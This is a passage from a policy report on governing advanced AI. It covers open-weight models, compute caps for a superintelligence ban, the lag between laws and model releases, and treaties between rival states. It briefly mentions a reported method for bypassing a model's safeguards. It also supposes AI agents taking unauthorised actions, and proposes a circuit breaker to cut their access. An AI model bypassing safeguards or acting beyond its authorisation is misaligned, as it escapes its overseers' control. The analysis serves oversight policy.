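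Open-weight models also help defenders. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient data to a supplier, and no company or foreign government can cut it off. They are cheap as well. AISI estimates that a long attack simulation costs $46 with Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 and about $85 with comparable closed models. But attackers pay the same low prices, so these models make a society more resilient only if enough defenders use them.

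Banning domestic companies from publishing model weights does not keep out open-weight models from other countries. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. It recommends developing an American alternative. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most promising chokepoint because few companies make them. Chip controls could slow the training of new models but would do little about the models people already have.

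### Forbidding superhuman AI and governing the rest

Some people want to restrict only the most dangerous AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it (Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The institute says almost 65,000 people signed, including eight Nobel laureates. "Superintelligence" in the statement refers to systems that could outperform people at nearly every cognitive task (The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*), which is roughly what "superhuman" means in this report.

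Nobody can test a system before building it, so a ban needs something that inspectors can measure in advance. The main proposals use compute. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues set very different limits:

| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | More than 10²⁷ operations in total, or 10²⁰ a second | New training runs above 10²⁴ operations |
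| Reporting or monitoring | Above 10²⁵ in total, or 10¹⁸ a second | Above 10²² |
| Main checks | Company reports and locks built into chips | Chip tracking and inspectors in data centres |
| Below the limit | Strict liability and licences | Existing AI stays in use |

The treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations is a thousand times lower and would forbid repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. The treaty would also ban clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored sites. If each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would need about four years to reach the limit, but it could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² in about two weeks.

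A fixed limit gets weaker as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given quality falls threefold a year, then after t years

equivalent compute at the limit = original limit × 3ᵗ

After five years, a model trained at the limit would be as capable as one that now takes 243 times as much compute. To keep the maximum capability constant, governments would have to lower Aguirre's cap from 10²⁷ FLOP to about 4 × 10²⁴. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre accepts that better algorithms and cheaper chips will make caps harder to maintain, but thinks caps would still gain valuable time. Models can also improve without a new base model. Z.ai says all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from further training of the same base model, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

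AI that does AI research makes this problem worse, because a permitted model could help find methods that make the limit obsolete. If such help raised the yearly improvement from threefold to tenfold, the limit would weaken by a factor of 100 in two years. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban some research and to stop progress before AI can automate AI research. Stopping in time may already be difficult if Anthropic's models have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which METR thought plausible.

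It is also much harder to check whether people are obeying a research ban than to count chips. Inspectors can find a data centre by its power use, but a useful algorithm might fit on a laptop. A ban on superhuman AI is therefore enforceable for a while, as long as only a few companies make the chips, but governments would have to keep tightening it. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, could expose sensitive information and would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist.

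Below the limit, Aguirre would impose strict liability for systems that are highly capable, general and able to act by themselves. It would not cover a self-driving car, which does only one job, or a powerful chatbot that only answers questions. This would give companies a reason to build safer kinds of AI, but after release a customer could easily add software that turns the chatbot into an agent. A court would then have to decide whether the developer should have expected that.

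Neither a ban nor liability would do much about many of the harms AI can cause without being superhuman. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, from Keep the Future Human, Aguirre himself doubts that safety rules would stop companies from replacing workers or governments from using AI for surveillance. The treaty would stop AI from getting much better at office work, but firms could keep adopting existing systems.

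### When models change faster than laws

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT, and the proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. The rules on high-risk uses such as hiring have been delayed and will apply almost seven years after the proposal.

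Anthropic, meanwhile, released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April. At one model every three months, a company would release about 21 between the Act's proposal and its enforcement. Even a law that took only 18 months would be too slow to keep up easily. If the length of cyber tasks AI can do doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 14-fold in 18 months. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 significantly outperformed this trend.

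Some rules, however, like a duty to test models and report accidents, apply equally well to each new model. Numbers and technical details, such as a compute threshold or a list of dangerous abilities, become outdated fastest.

Delegated rules address this by letting a legislature set the aims and a regulator update the details. The Commission can already change the AI Act's compute threshold this way, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. But this moves important decisions to officials whom voters cannot remove and whom companies may find easier to lobby.

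A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This is useful for measures based on uncertain forecasts, because supporters have to show that the rule still helps. But legislatures can renew bad rules out of habit. The US Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. For AI, a sunset clause would work better if it required an independent review before the vote. Companies might otherwise delay compliance, hoping the rule will lapse.

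Both remedies need regulators who understand the technology. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence for the June order. According to the company, the evidence concerned a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which revealed minor flaws that other public models could also find. A regulator with skilled testers could have checked this account by trying the method on several models, then published what it could safely reveal. Governments have to compete with AI companies for such testers, and staff may be lenient with a company they hope to work for later.

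Some rules can take effect automatically. After automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast. A similar rule could cut an AI agent's access to outside systems after a set number of unauthorised actions. It would need testing, because an attacker might trigger it to shut down a service.

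### Agreements between rival states

A country that restricts its own developers may fall behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. Each government can therefore want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop first.

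An agreement can solve this if each side can detect cheating before the cheater gains much from it. Suppose inspectors need three months to find a secret project. Cheating is hardly worth the risk if three months of progress brings only a small advantage, but the inspectors would be too late if automated research produced years of progress in that time. A treaty is therefore easier to reach before AI research speeds up that much, although the danger may seem less urgent then.

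The proposals of November 2026 fall far short of such a treaty. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate" (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). On 23 November, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A week later, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

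| Proposal | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Incident alerts and some outside testing | Deadlines, common risk limits, and the US, China, Google and Meta |
| Manchester Compact | Human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks | An agreed text, and a body that could enforce it |
| UN framework | Oversight that could cover every country | Agreed limits, and inspectors with legal powers |

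The Paris Call could still be useful, because a warning about a new kind of attack helps whoever receives it, and sharing it takes little effort. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and cannot bind its members. The UN Security Council can bind countries, but either the United States or China could veto its decision.

Arms control suggests that rivals could start with AI agreements they can verify. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, where they could detect one another's explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Large data centres and shipments of advanced chips are much easier to observe than algorithms, so rivals could first exchange records of both and let inspectors check a sample.
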